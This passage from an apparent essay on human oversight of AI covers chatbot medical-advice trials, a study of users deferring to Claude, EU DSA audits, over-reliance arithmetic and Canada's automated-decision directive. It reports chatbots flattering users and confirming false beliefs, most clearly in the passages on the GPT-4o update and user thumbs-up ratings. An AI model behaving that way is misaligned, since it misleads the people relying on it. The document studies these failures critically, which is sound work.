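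A member of the public who asks software for medical advice knows things that a doctor reading a sepsis alert could not, such as how the pain feels and how suddenly it began, but may not know which of these facts matter. The law offers some protection, since the FDA treats software that gives patients medical recommendations as a device and several American states are suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's advice. But neither the FDA nor a court checks the advice at the time the person is deciding whether to go to hospital.

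### How presentation shapes a choice

A system can influence a choice without making it. Suppose a health app responds to someone with a headache:

| Technique | What the app might do |
|---|---|
| Order | List "rest at home" above "see a doctor today" |
| Default | Book a paid video consultation unless the user unticks a box |
| Framing | Write "99 in 100 such headaches are harmless" instead of "1 in 100 is dangerous" |
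| Omission | Leave out the free telephone advice line |
| Tailoring | Stress price to one user and speed to another, based on what each has bought before |

Evidence for these effects varies in quality. For the effect of order, Sunstein (2024) points out that people are more likely to choose a television station numbered 2 or 3 than one numbered 150 or 200, even though changing channel takes almost no effort, but popular stations may also get the low numbers. Kentucky's bail recommendations worked much like a default, and judges became clearly more lenient even though they could easily depart from the recommendations.

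In the West Point experiment, describing an adviser as well tested swayed cadets but not the sample of young members of the public, so framing that affects professionals may not affect laypeople.

As an example of omission, the legal scholar Karen Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, cites a report that the average Facebook user had about 1,500 posts available each day and looked at 300. Facebook's ranking largely determined which four-fifths went unseen, although we can't tell from this figure what people would have done if they had seen them. Flattery is a crude form of tailoring, and the experiment on real quarrels showed that it can make people surer they are in the right.

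### Hypernudges

Yeung argues that software makes nudges far more powerful. A nudge is a way of presenting a choice that predictably changes people's behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing their incentives. A speed hump is a fixed nudge that slows every vehicle, including ambulances. Google Maps, by contrast, suggests a route, tracks whether the driver follows it, and adjusts its advice to live traffic. Yeung calls this continuously updated, personalised form a "hypernudge". Its designer learns from each person's reactions and from trends across the population, and can reach millions of people with one change.

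Suppose the health app tests a new layout every week and keeps whichever version sells more consultations. If each of ten changes raises sales by 5%, sales will be 63% higher after ten weeks. This can happen without any single change looking objectionable, and without anyone at the company intending to mislead users.

Yeung worries that designers can use hypernudges for their own profit, that many nudges work by bypassing deliberate thought, and that trade secrecy hides how they work. Asking for consent doesn't solve this. Yeung cites an estimate that reading every online privacy policy a person accepts would take 244 hours a year. Facebook once altered the feeds of nearly 700,000 people to test whether emotions spread between users, and claimed they had consented by accepting its terms of service. Yeung adds that agreeing to share data is different from agreeing to be deceived.

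The usual reply is that every way of presenting options influences choice. A shop has to put something by the door, and a chatbot has to mention one option first. Sunstein (2015) concludes in *The Ethics of Nudging* that people can reasonably object to particular nudges but not to nudging in general.

No one can reasonably demand a perfectly neutral presentation, but Yeung's argument doesn't depend on one. Google Maps constantly adjusts its directions and usually serves the driver's own goal, so constant adjustment can't be the whole problem. The problem arises when the designer profits from one choice and the user can't see how the system favours it. Everyone in a cafeteria sees the same counter, and a critic can photograph it, whereas two people who ask an app the same question may see different answers without knowing it. Yeung's argument is therefore stronger as a case for outside inspection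 than for banning hypernudges.

### A trial of medical advice

A chatbot can fail to help the people it advises even when it isn't selling anything. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, reports an Oxford-led trial in 2024 that gave 1,298 UK adults one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache that began at the cinema. Participants listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

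The researchers randomly assigned people to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or no chatbot. People without a chatbot could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

| | Models given the whole scenario | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named at least one relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

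People with and without a chatbot chose the right action about equally often, but those without one had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

People often left out information the models needed. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 people omitted important details from their first message, and only seven of them mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes, such as giving too much weight to a stray term like "Saudi Arabia". Two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

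On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when working alone. Participants' final answers included a relevant condition only about half as often as the models mentioned one. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33 in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

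Comparing the participants with the models alone is a little unfair to the participants, because the models received a tidy summary written by doctors, which nobody has at home. The comparison with the people who had no chatbot is more useful, and it reflects worse on the chatbots.

These models are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking patients for details they have left out. Microsoft's diagnostic system could also ask questions, but only in simulated cases. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to have more medical knowledge but say it is unclear whether people using them will do any better. Their participants weren't ill or afraid, so the trial can't show how people with real symptoms behave.

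### How often people hand over their judgement

To study people's own problems, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. They had a Claude model rate conversations for three kinds of "disempowerment potential", meaning a risk that the user would:

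- come to believe something false, as when the chatbot confirms a delusion
- let the chatbot decide what is right or wrong
- let it make personal decisions or write personal messages that ought to reflect the user's own values

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would still mean 76,000 severe cases daily. The other two kinds each appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations.

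Rates varied widely by topic. Software development made up about 40% of conversations, and under 1% of those had moderate or severe potential of any kind. The rate was about 5% for health and 8% for relationships and lifestyle. Some people asked for the exact wording of romantic messages, sent them, and later expressed regret with comments like "it wasn't me".

Users mostly asked for this kind of help and seldom pushed back. They also gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential than to others. A company that relied on ratings would therefore miss the problem, much as OpenAI did when it released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users.

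The rates measure risk rather than actual harm. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had acted out of line with their values in 0.018%. These figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message has little reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

The rates of severe potential could also be too high. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and this measure counts a moderate case that the model rated severe as agreement. If the model wrongly rated four in every 10,000 conversations as severe for false beliefs, those errors would make up more than half of its severe ratings in that category. The rates by topic are more informative, because this kind of error is less likely to explain an eightfold difference between relationships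 and software.

Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users sent to Anthropic as feedback. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. Different people may have started sending feedback, or people may have come to trust AI more.

### Testing with real users

Testing the models on exam questions alone would have missed the failures in the medical trial. Bean and colleagues gave the same models 236 medical exam questions on topics that matched the trial's scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

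The researchers also replaced the human participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients chose the right action 57.3% of the time, well above the human rate, but their results poorly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. Real people also varied much more in their choices than the simulated patients, who were either all right or all wrong, ten out of ten, in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario.

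Bean and colleagues want developers of products that advise the public to test them on people before release. They paid 1,298 participants £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total, so a large company can hardly object to the price, even with the doctors' time added. The time required is a better objection, since collecting the data took nearly eight weeks and a developer would have to repeat the test after major updates.

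A reasonable standard would be that people do at least as well with the product as with whatever they would otherwise use. All three chatbots would have failed on identifying conditions and roughly matched the alternative on choosing an action. This standard restricts what a company can sell as medical help, but anyone could still ask a chatbot about a headache.

### Showing uncertainty in the answer

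A chatbot could warn users when its advice is doubtful, but its stated confidence is a weak guide. Vardi and Sedoc explain that a model may express high confidence and then reverse its recommendation when someone rewords or repeats the question. The company could reword and repeat the question itself, then tell the user, for example, that the advice changed in two of five attempts.

Vardi and Sedoc did not test whether people act more sensibly after seeing such a result. A layperson might not know what to do with "two of five". Telling users what would change the advice would probably help more, for instance that a headache that reached full strength within a minute needs an ambulance. This would also prompt users to mention a detail they may have left out.

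### Monitoring by the company and access for outsiders

Sharma and colleagues found that risky conversations are about eight times as common in one topic as in another, which no single user could have discovered. They used Clio, a tool that uses language models to sort conversations into groups and summarise each group, so researchers can study patterns without reading people's chats. A company could run the same analysis after every update and investigate if a rate doubled.

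The company still chooses what to count and what to publish, and it can't see what users do after they close the chat. Outsiders need some access of their own, which the EU's Digital Services Act provides for very large services.

Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires these services to assess the "systemic risks" of their design, algorithms and use at least once a year, and before launching any function likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They must also undergo and pay for an independent audit at least once a year, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

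On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act. This category is for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply and must assess risks including harm to users' mental and physical well-being, according to *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

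It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT this covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that its search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but that most people use the ordinary chat, which doesn't always search the web. They argue that the chat could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If regulators disagree, the assessment could leave out the conversations in which people are most likely to defer to ChatGPT's judgement.

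Researchers vetted by regulators will be able to request data from OpenAI to study these risks. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit, is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. Other researchers can get only what is publicly accessible on the service, which works for studying a social media feed but is of little use for private chats.

### What the yearly audits have found

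Auditors have been willing to find fault with the platforms. In 2024 they examined 19 services and reached at least some negative conclusions about every one except Wikipedia, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. In 2025, 19 services received negative opinions and only two received positive ones. It is hard to judge from these totals how serious the failings were.

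The methods behind the audits are less impressive. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) studied the public versions of the 2024 audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The EU's Digital Services Act bans advertising based on profiling when a platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. Meta's auditors based "reasonable certainty" on users' stated age, so a 13-year-old who claimed to be 20 would count as an adult. YouTube's auditors said they had checked how well YouTube distinguishes minors from adults, but they published no accuracy figures.

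TikTok seems to have received a worse audit result than YouTube because its auditors were candid. They admitted that they lacked the evidence to confirm that TikTok's controls over recommendations had worked all year, and TikTok received a negative conclusion. YouTube received a positive one based on claims without published figures. An auditor who looks less closely may therefore produce a better result for the client.

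Platforms can also change auditors. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that X replaced its auditor, FTI Consulting, with BDO after FTI criticised X on matters that the Commission was already investigating. X may have had other reasons, but its freedom to choose its auditor puts auditors under the same pressure as in New York's hiring audits.

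The platforms' own risk assessments have given little detail on the matters Yeung worries about. EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* reports that civil society groups found too little analysis in the first round of how features such as recommendation algorithms create risks, and too little data on whether countermeasures worked. The 2026 reports, now published, are so long and legalistic that Scott and Jahangir's publication built an AI tool to search them, which they describe in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (2026).

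Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors create simulated users and record what the platform shows them. An auditor could run 1,000 accounts that ask a health app the same question, then compare what the answers put first, what they leave out and how they are tailored. This would reveal much of what a single user can't see. But simulated patients poorly predicted real people's decisions in the medical trial, so an audit of advice would also need human participants.

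### Protection, paternalism and privacy

A company could prevent some harm by making its chatbot refuse to discuss symptoms or relationships. With 2024 models, this refusal might have made little difference to people in the medical trial, since they did at least as well without a chatbot. Refusing would do more harm if newer models help people more, especially those who can't get a doctor's appointment.

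Refusal can also be disrespectful. A chatbot that refuses to write a difficult message because people ought to write their own imposes its designer's view of how to live. Sharma and colleagues don't treat deference as harmful in itself, because people sensibly defer to doctors and sometimes choose to let others lead. They care whether someone ends up with false beliefs or acts against their own values, and a transcript rarely reveals those values.

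Milder measures leave the choice with the user. A chatbot could draft a message and ask which parts sound wrong, or ask when a headache began before mentioning stress. Firm instructions make sense when a delay could kill, as with a sudden, severe headache, and the user can still ignore them.

Protecting individuals also means monitoring what they write, which produces many false alerts when the problem is rare. In the Claude study, about one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Among 300,000 conversations, it would correctly flag 900 and wrongly flag about 2,990, so more than three-quarters of its alerts would be false.

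A false alert does little damage if it only makes the chatbot mention a helpline. But if alerts send conversations to an employee or the police, nearly 3,000 people lose their privacy needlessly, and others may stop asking about the things that trouble them most. Companies should therefore need a much stronger reason to let a person read a chat than to count it in a total. Vetted researchers could often work from such totals too, if they can choose some of the questions.

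## Setting the level of oversight by reliance

A monitor whose alerts are mostly false may still be worth running if the true ones prevent enough harm. To judge that for any kind of oversight, a deployer first needs an estimate of how much harm its system does. A deliberately simple model multiplies four numbers:

expected harm from accepted errors = N · e · a · h

Here *N* is the number of decisions, *e* the error rate, *a* the over-reliance rate (the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers accept) and *h* the average harm per accepted error. At the sepsis hospital, 1,000 recommendations with a 10% error rate and a 70% over-reliance rate result in 70 accepted errors.

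Compare two invented systems that each handle a million decisions a year:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that are wrong | 2% | 15% |
| Wrong recommendations that reviewers accept | 90% | 10% |
| Accepted errors | 18,000 | 15,000 |

If each accepted error does the same harm, A does 20% more harm than B, even though a regulator looking only at error rates would worry far more about B.

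A more accurate system can also cause as much harm as before if reviewers rely on it more. Suppose an update cuts a system's error rate from 5% to 2%, which the designer can truthfully advertise as 60% fewer errors, but reviewers who used to accept 40% of its errors now accept all of them. A million decisions led to 20,000 accepted errors before the update (1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.40) and still do after it (1,000,000 × 0.02 × 1.00).

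### What the four numbers leave out

System B looks good partly because the formula ignores the right advice that its reviewers reject. People who turn down 90% of wrong recommendations are probably suspicious of right ones too. A fuller version adds that cost:

total harm = N · e · a · h + N · (1 − e) · f · b

Here *f* is the false-override rate from the break-even rule, and *b* is the benefit lost each time reviewers reject a right recommendation. If B's reviewers reject 20% of right recommendations and A's reject 1%, B loses 170,000 right recommendations and A loses 9,800. B then does more harm overall than A if rejecting a right recommendation is at least 2% as bad as accepting a wrong one.

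The harm from an error depends heavily on how quickly someone can correct it. Suppose a benefits agency wrongly stops a family's payment of £100 a week. If a phone call restores the payment after two weeks, the family goes without £200. If the family has to wait 40 weeks for a tribunal, it goes without £4,000. Faster appeals would cut *h* by 95% here without any change to the software or the reviewers. But appeals only help people who know that something went wrong, and they can't reverse some harms, such as a death from untreated sepsis.

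Errors also do more damage when many deployers share them. Suppose ten employers each use a tool that wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants, and the recruiters always follow it. If the tools make errors independently, a good applicant who applies to all ten employers can expect about one wrongful rejection and will almost never get ten. If all ten employers use the same tool and it treats each person the same way every time, nine in ten good applicants are never wrongly rejected and the other one is rejected by all ten employers. The average is one wrongful rejection per good applicant in both cases, so the deployers would have to use a higher *h* for the shared tool to reflect the extra damage. An employer can't tell from its own records that the other nine rejected the same people.

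### Why reliance moves

A deployer can't measure *a* once and treat it as a fixed property of its staff, partly because people check less when checking rarely turns up errors. A reviewer of System B sees a wrong recommendation about once in seven cases, while a reviewer of System A sees one in fifty. In-Mind's review *Human oversight of AI* reports that people also find it harder to tell right output from wrong as systems become more advanced. Its example is software that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, supervised by doctors who manage 80%, and the review asks how often those doctors could tell which diagnoses were wrong.

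Reliance can rise even if reviewers stay just as alert, because designers tend to fix the easy errors first. A system might make 40 errors per 1,000 recommendations, half of them obvious slips and half mistakes about technical rules. At the detection rates from the greenhouse gas experiment (82% for slips and 31% for technical mistakes), reviewers would accept about 17 of the 40. If the designer then removes every slip, the error rate halves, but reviewers still accept about 14 of the remaining 20. The over-reliance rate rises from 44% to 69%, and harm falls by only about a fifth.

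People can rely heavily on an inaccurate system, though. Prison staff in Catalonia agree 96.8% of the time with RisCanvi, a score for the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, according to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. Yet only about 18% of the people it flags go on to reoffend (its positive predictive value). Staff see the score first and then press one button to confirm it or another to change it, so they never have to state a view of their own. The 96.8% covers all scores, including low ones that are probably right, so staff may agree less often with wrong scores.

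### Fading skills: the colonoscopy studies

Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to correct the software. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 to point out growths during colonoscopies, which are camera examinations of the bowel. The clinics used the AI only on some days, so the researchers could see how doctors who had started to use it performed without it.

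In the three months before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that regular use of AI made the doctors less focused and less motivated when it was off.

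The study can't establish that the AI caused the drop. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients and the pace of work may both have changed. Detection rates also fell most at the clinics where they had started highest, as would happen if those early rates were partly luck. Zhou (2025) adds in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that nobody recorded how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which can strongly affect how many adenomas they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

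The result I find hardest to square with a simple story of lost skill

 comes from the days when the AI was on. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, which is lower than the 28.4% they had managed before they had any AI, although the difference could be chance. Busier clinics or lower-risk patients would explain why both figures fell. Budzyń and colleagues offer another reading, in which earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI because they compared it with doctors whose unaided performance had already slipped.

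A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. The figures for less experienced doctors were 31.9% and 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant.

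Both studies could be right, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI while the Polish ones still used it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off. Their result also doesn't rule out some loss, since the margin of error for experienced doctors extends down to a detection rate of about 23%. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting such effects are. That conclusion seems right for now, and it gives a deployer a reason to test its own staff.

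### When a reviewer makes people readier to use the software

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people, just over half of them students at ETH Zurich, to predict how American pupils had ranked in a maths test. Participants saw a short profile of each pupil and chose whether to get an estimate from a statistical model or another person. They knew both sources were typically off by 15 to 20 percentiles. The researchers also picked human estimates within two percentiles of the model's, so participants were reacting almost entirely to the label.

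People who had to submit the model's estimate unchanged chose the model 66% of the time, compared with about 73% for those who could adjust it. The second group was also more confident in its predictions (48 out of 100, against 41), but its adjustments made the predictions less accurate. People were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones, and when they did adjust a bad estimate, they tended to move it less.

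These participants had little to contribute, since they saw only the profile that the model had used and never learned whether they had been right. A doctor at a bedside knows much more. *Putting a Human in the Loop*, the researchers' summary on Oxford Law Blogs, acknowledges that the trade-off will depend on how reliable the software is and what the reviewer knows. The experiment still shows that being able to adjust software can make it more attractive to users without improving their decisions. In-Mind reports strong evidence that people affected by decisions are also more comfortable with AI when a person is involved, and warns that this holds even if the person improves nothing.

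In the model, a reassuring reviewer raises *N*. Suppose the public would let an agency use software for 600,000 decisions a year without reviewers and for a million with them. The software is wrong 5% of the time, and the reviewers catch only 5% of its errors. Accepted errors rise from 30,000 to 47,500. If the agency's staff used to handle the other 400,000 cases and got fewer than about 4.4% of them wrong, adding the reviewers has increased the total number of errors.

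### Choosing what to pay for

A benefits agency could start by giving its own caseworkers a few hundred old cases with known answers, including about 100 where the software's recommendation is wrong. If they accept 60 of the wrong recommendations, the agency can estimate *a* at about 60%, to within about ten percentage points. The caseworkers should have their usual workload during the test, because they would do better in a quiet room than they do on the job. The agency should also count the right recommendations they reject, and have them judge some cases without the software for comparison.

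In this invented example, the agency makes 100,000 decisions a year, 5% of the recommendations are wrong, caseworkers accept 60% of the wrong ones, and each accepted error costs a claimant £1,000. That is 3,000 accepted errors and £3 million of harm a year. The agency can then compare how much of that harm each kind of oversight would prevent, after subtracting the harm from any right decisions it would spoil, as the break-even rule for case review requires.

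| Measure | Cost a year | Share of accepted errors prevented | Harm avoided | Harm avoided per £1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a random sample and repair the faults it reveals | £50,000 | 10% | £300,000 | £6.00 |
| Second review of the 10,000 least certain cases | £100,000 | 15% | £450,000 | £4.50 |
| Outside audit, followed by repairs | £150,000 | 20% | £600,000 | £4.00 |
| Approval before each major update | £200,000 | 15% | £450,000 | £2.25 |
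| Second review of every case | £500,000 | 20% | £600,000 | £1.20 |

Each measure looks worthwhile on its own, but leaves fewer errors for the next to prevent. If the agency adopts them from the top down, and each prevents its share of the remaining errors, about 1,560 errors are left after the first four. Reviewing every case would then prevent about £312,000 of harm but cost £500,000, so the agency should stop at four.

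Even if the software, its error rate and the harm from each error stay the same, a change in reliance changes which oversight is worth paying for. If caseworkers accepted 10% of wrong recommendations, the harm would be £500,000 a year, and only sampling would pay for itself, by a narrow margin. If they accepted all of them, the harm would be £5 million a year, and even the second review of every case would be worth its cost.

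If caseworkers accept every error because the errors are hard to see, a second caseworker will probably accept them too, and the 20% in the table is too optimistic. High reliance makes oversight more valuable in general, but it makes human review a worse form of oversight. The agency would do better to spend the money on audits and repairs, or on more information for its reviewers.

The ratio also doesn't distinguish losses the agency can refund from losses it can't. Sampling and audits usually find an error after it has taken effect. Where an error could lead to someone dying or losing their children, the agency should give more weight to approval before use and to review of individual cases, even if the ratio is worse.

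### When to look again

Because reliance changes over time, the agency should decide before launch what level would prompt it to act. It might plant 50 known errors in caseworkers' queues each quarter and act if caseworkers accept 38 or more. If the true acceptance rate is still 60%, this threshold would give a false alarm in about 1% of quarters. If the rate has risen to 80%, the agency has about an 81% chance of detecting the rise in the first quarter. A threshold of 32 would catch more real changes, but at a true rate of 60% it would give a false alarm in about a third of quarters.

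The agency should run a new test whenever the model is updated, the screen layout changes, the workload changes sharply or many new staff join, regardless of the quarterly figures. It also needs to write down in advance how it will respond to a warning, for instance by doubling the sample, bringing in an auditor or no longer using the software for one group of claimants. Managers who have to devise a response after the warning will be tempted to wait another quarter.

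Some official guidance already suggests monitoring how people use these systems. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), written for EU institutions to assess themselves, includes error detection rates, override frequency, planted errors, reaction times and periodic tests of staff without the software. It suggests checking a set share of logged decisions, such as 10%, and says an institution should re-evaluate its oversight whenever it updates the system. In July 2025, the Dutch data protection authority asked for ongoing monitoring through metrics, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

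The checklist doesn't set an acceptable detection rate or connect the results to a level of oversight. An institution could tick the box for measuring errors, find that its staff miss 90% of them, and have no instruction about what to do. The EDPS does warn that a system which needs frequent correction to avoid harm shouldn't go into use.

### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government already adjusts oversight to the stakes. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts systems into four levels. Unlike laws that apply only once software has influenced a decision strongly enough, it also covers systems that merely assist an officer who makes the final decision, as the Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains. The version in force in early 2024 set these requirements, among others:

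| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely impact | Little or none | Moderate | High | Very high |
| How long it lasts | Brief, reversible | Short-term, probably reversible | Ongoing, hard to reverse | Permanent |
| Final decision | Software may decide | Software may decide | A person must decide | A person must decide |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
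| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

A department finds its level with the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire about risk and mitigation. The 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points, and the 41 mitigation questions up to 77. A score of up to 25% of the risk points means Level I, up to 50% Level II, up to 75% Level III, and anything higher Level IV. The department completes the questionnaire at the design stage and again before launch, and publishes the final result.

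Much of this fits the harm model well. The levels take account of severity and reversibility, which make up most of *h*, and a department can estimate both before anyone uses the system. The tool also recommends more frequent reviews for systems that handle many cases. Publishing the results lets outsiders challenge them.

The levels don't measure *a*, how often staff accept wrong output. The tool's six risk areas are the project, the system, the algorithm, the decision, its impact and the data, and none of them covers it. Two Level III systems with the same error rate would face the same requirements even if staff accepted 10% of one system's errors and 90% of the other's, so that the second did nine times as much harm. If reliance on a system rose from 40% to 100% after launch while its error rate stayed the same, the harm would be two and a half times as great, but the system's level wouldn't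 change. The international matrix for medical software also leaves out *a*.

The tool cuts a department's risk score by 15% if the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points. Suppose a project scores 92 of the 169 risk points, or 54%, which puts it at Level III. With 62 mitigation points, its score falls to 78.2, or 46%, and it drops to Level II, where no person has to make the final decision. The mitigation areas are consultation, data quality, procedural fairness and privacy, so the department could apparently earn this reduction without testing whether its staff notice errors. Departments that don't know the answer to a question are also instructed to pick the option with the lowest score. Under that rule, a question about reliance would be counterproductive, because a department that had never measured it would get the lowest risk score.

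At Levels III and IV, the directive requires a human to make the decision but does not require a check on whether the human improves it. This could make the highest-stakes decisions less accurate for a system like the sepsis hospital's, where doctors' overrides added errors.

In *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (November 2024), the Government of Canada proposed that departments document human overrides, complaints and unexpected impacts, and use these records to find and correct problems. The records would help, but they would cover only the recommendations that staff rejected. To estimate *a*, a department would also have to check a sample of the recommendations that staff accepted.

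Canada could keep its four levels and treat them as a starting point. A department would test its staff before launch, and if they accepted more than, say, 20 of the system's errors per 1,000 decisions, the system would have to meet the audit and approval requirements of the next level up. It would move back down if a later test showed improvement. Departments that skipped the test would have to assume that staff accept every error.

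### Is reliance too hard to measure?

Small deployers may not be able to afford testing. If an agency has caseworkers judge 400 old cases at six minutes each, the work takes 40 hours and costs about £1,200 at £30 an hour, plus the cost of preparing the cases. That is trivial compared with £3 million of harm, but it is a lot for a charity that uses a scoring tool 200 times a year, and the charity may not have 400 old cases. A small deployer could instead use results from the designer's tests on similar users, or assume high reliance and choose its oversight by impact.

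Gaming is a more serious worry. A deployer that wants a good result can plant obvious errors, pick its best staff or tell them that a test is coming. It can also train them to reject almost everything, which would lower *a* but harm claimants who should have been approved. Publishing the false-override rate next to the over-reliance rate would expose this last tactic. To counter the others, an auditor could plant errors that the system has actually made and choose the staff at random. Some gaming would remain, as it does with hospital waiting times and school exam results. But the usual alternatives are an acceptance rate, which is weak evidence about errors, or the deployer's assurance that a human is in charge, which is even easier to fake.

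### What if the system deserves its trust?

People may rely heavily on a system because it works well. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial with 105,934 participants in which breast screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer. If radiologists had disregarded the AI out of caution, screening might have missed up to 1.4 of those cancers per 1,000 women. On this view, oversight should respond to the gap between how much people trust a system and how much trust it merits, without discouraging well-earned trust.

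The harm model mostly supports the same conclusion. It counts only accepted wrong advice as harm, so a system that is wrong once in 1,000 cases causes 1,000 accepted errors per million decisions even if people accept all its advice, compared with 15,000 for System B and its sceptical reviewers. The fuller formula also counts what people lose by rejecting good advice.

But the gap alone can't set the level of oversight. Suppose a system is right 98% of the time, and its users can't tell which 2% is wrong and sensibly follow it every time. Their trust matches its merit, but they still accept 20,000 errors in a million decisions. If some of those errors kill people, someone should be looking for them. The size of the gap helps decide where to intervene. A large gap suggests helping the reviewers with better screens, feedback or more time. If there is no gap and the harm is still high, the designer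 has to improve the system or the deployer has to restrict its use.

### Are people owed a human decision?

Some people would reject the whole calculation. The Montréal Declaration, a widly signed statement of principles for AI, holds that where time and circumstances permit, a human must make the final decision on anything that affects a person's life, quality of life or reputation. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, likewise argue that people should make high-risk decisions, with AI only supporting them. Most of Sele and Chugunova's participants also believed that a human should almost always monitor algorithmic decisions, although their own adjustments had made the predictions worse.

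The best case for this position is that a defendant facing prison may want to be judged by someone who can listen, show mercy and answer for the sentence afterwards. This case doesn't depend on accuracy, because reducing *e* wouldn't give the defendant such a judge. The harm model can't be used to refute it, because the model measures errors and the claim is about how one person ought to treat another.

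A right to a human decision can lead to more errors. At the sepsis hospital, review added 15 errors per 1,000 patients, so some patients might reasonably have preferred the software's advice. The right seems strongest where someone is being judged, as in sentencing or a disciplinary hearing. It seems weakest where the person mainly wants a correct answer, as in reading a scan, and people could be free to waive it in those cases.

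Where the right to a human decision applies, measuring reliance matters more. The Montréal Declaration requires the human decision to be "free and informed". A judge who confirms every score within a few seconds, without opening the file, has not given the defendant such a decision, even if every score was right. Courts that promise a human decision should therefore test whether the judge's conclusion changes when the facts of the case change but the score stays the same.
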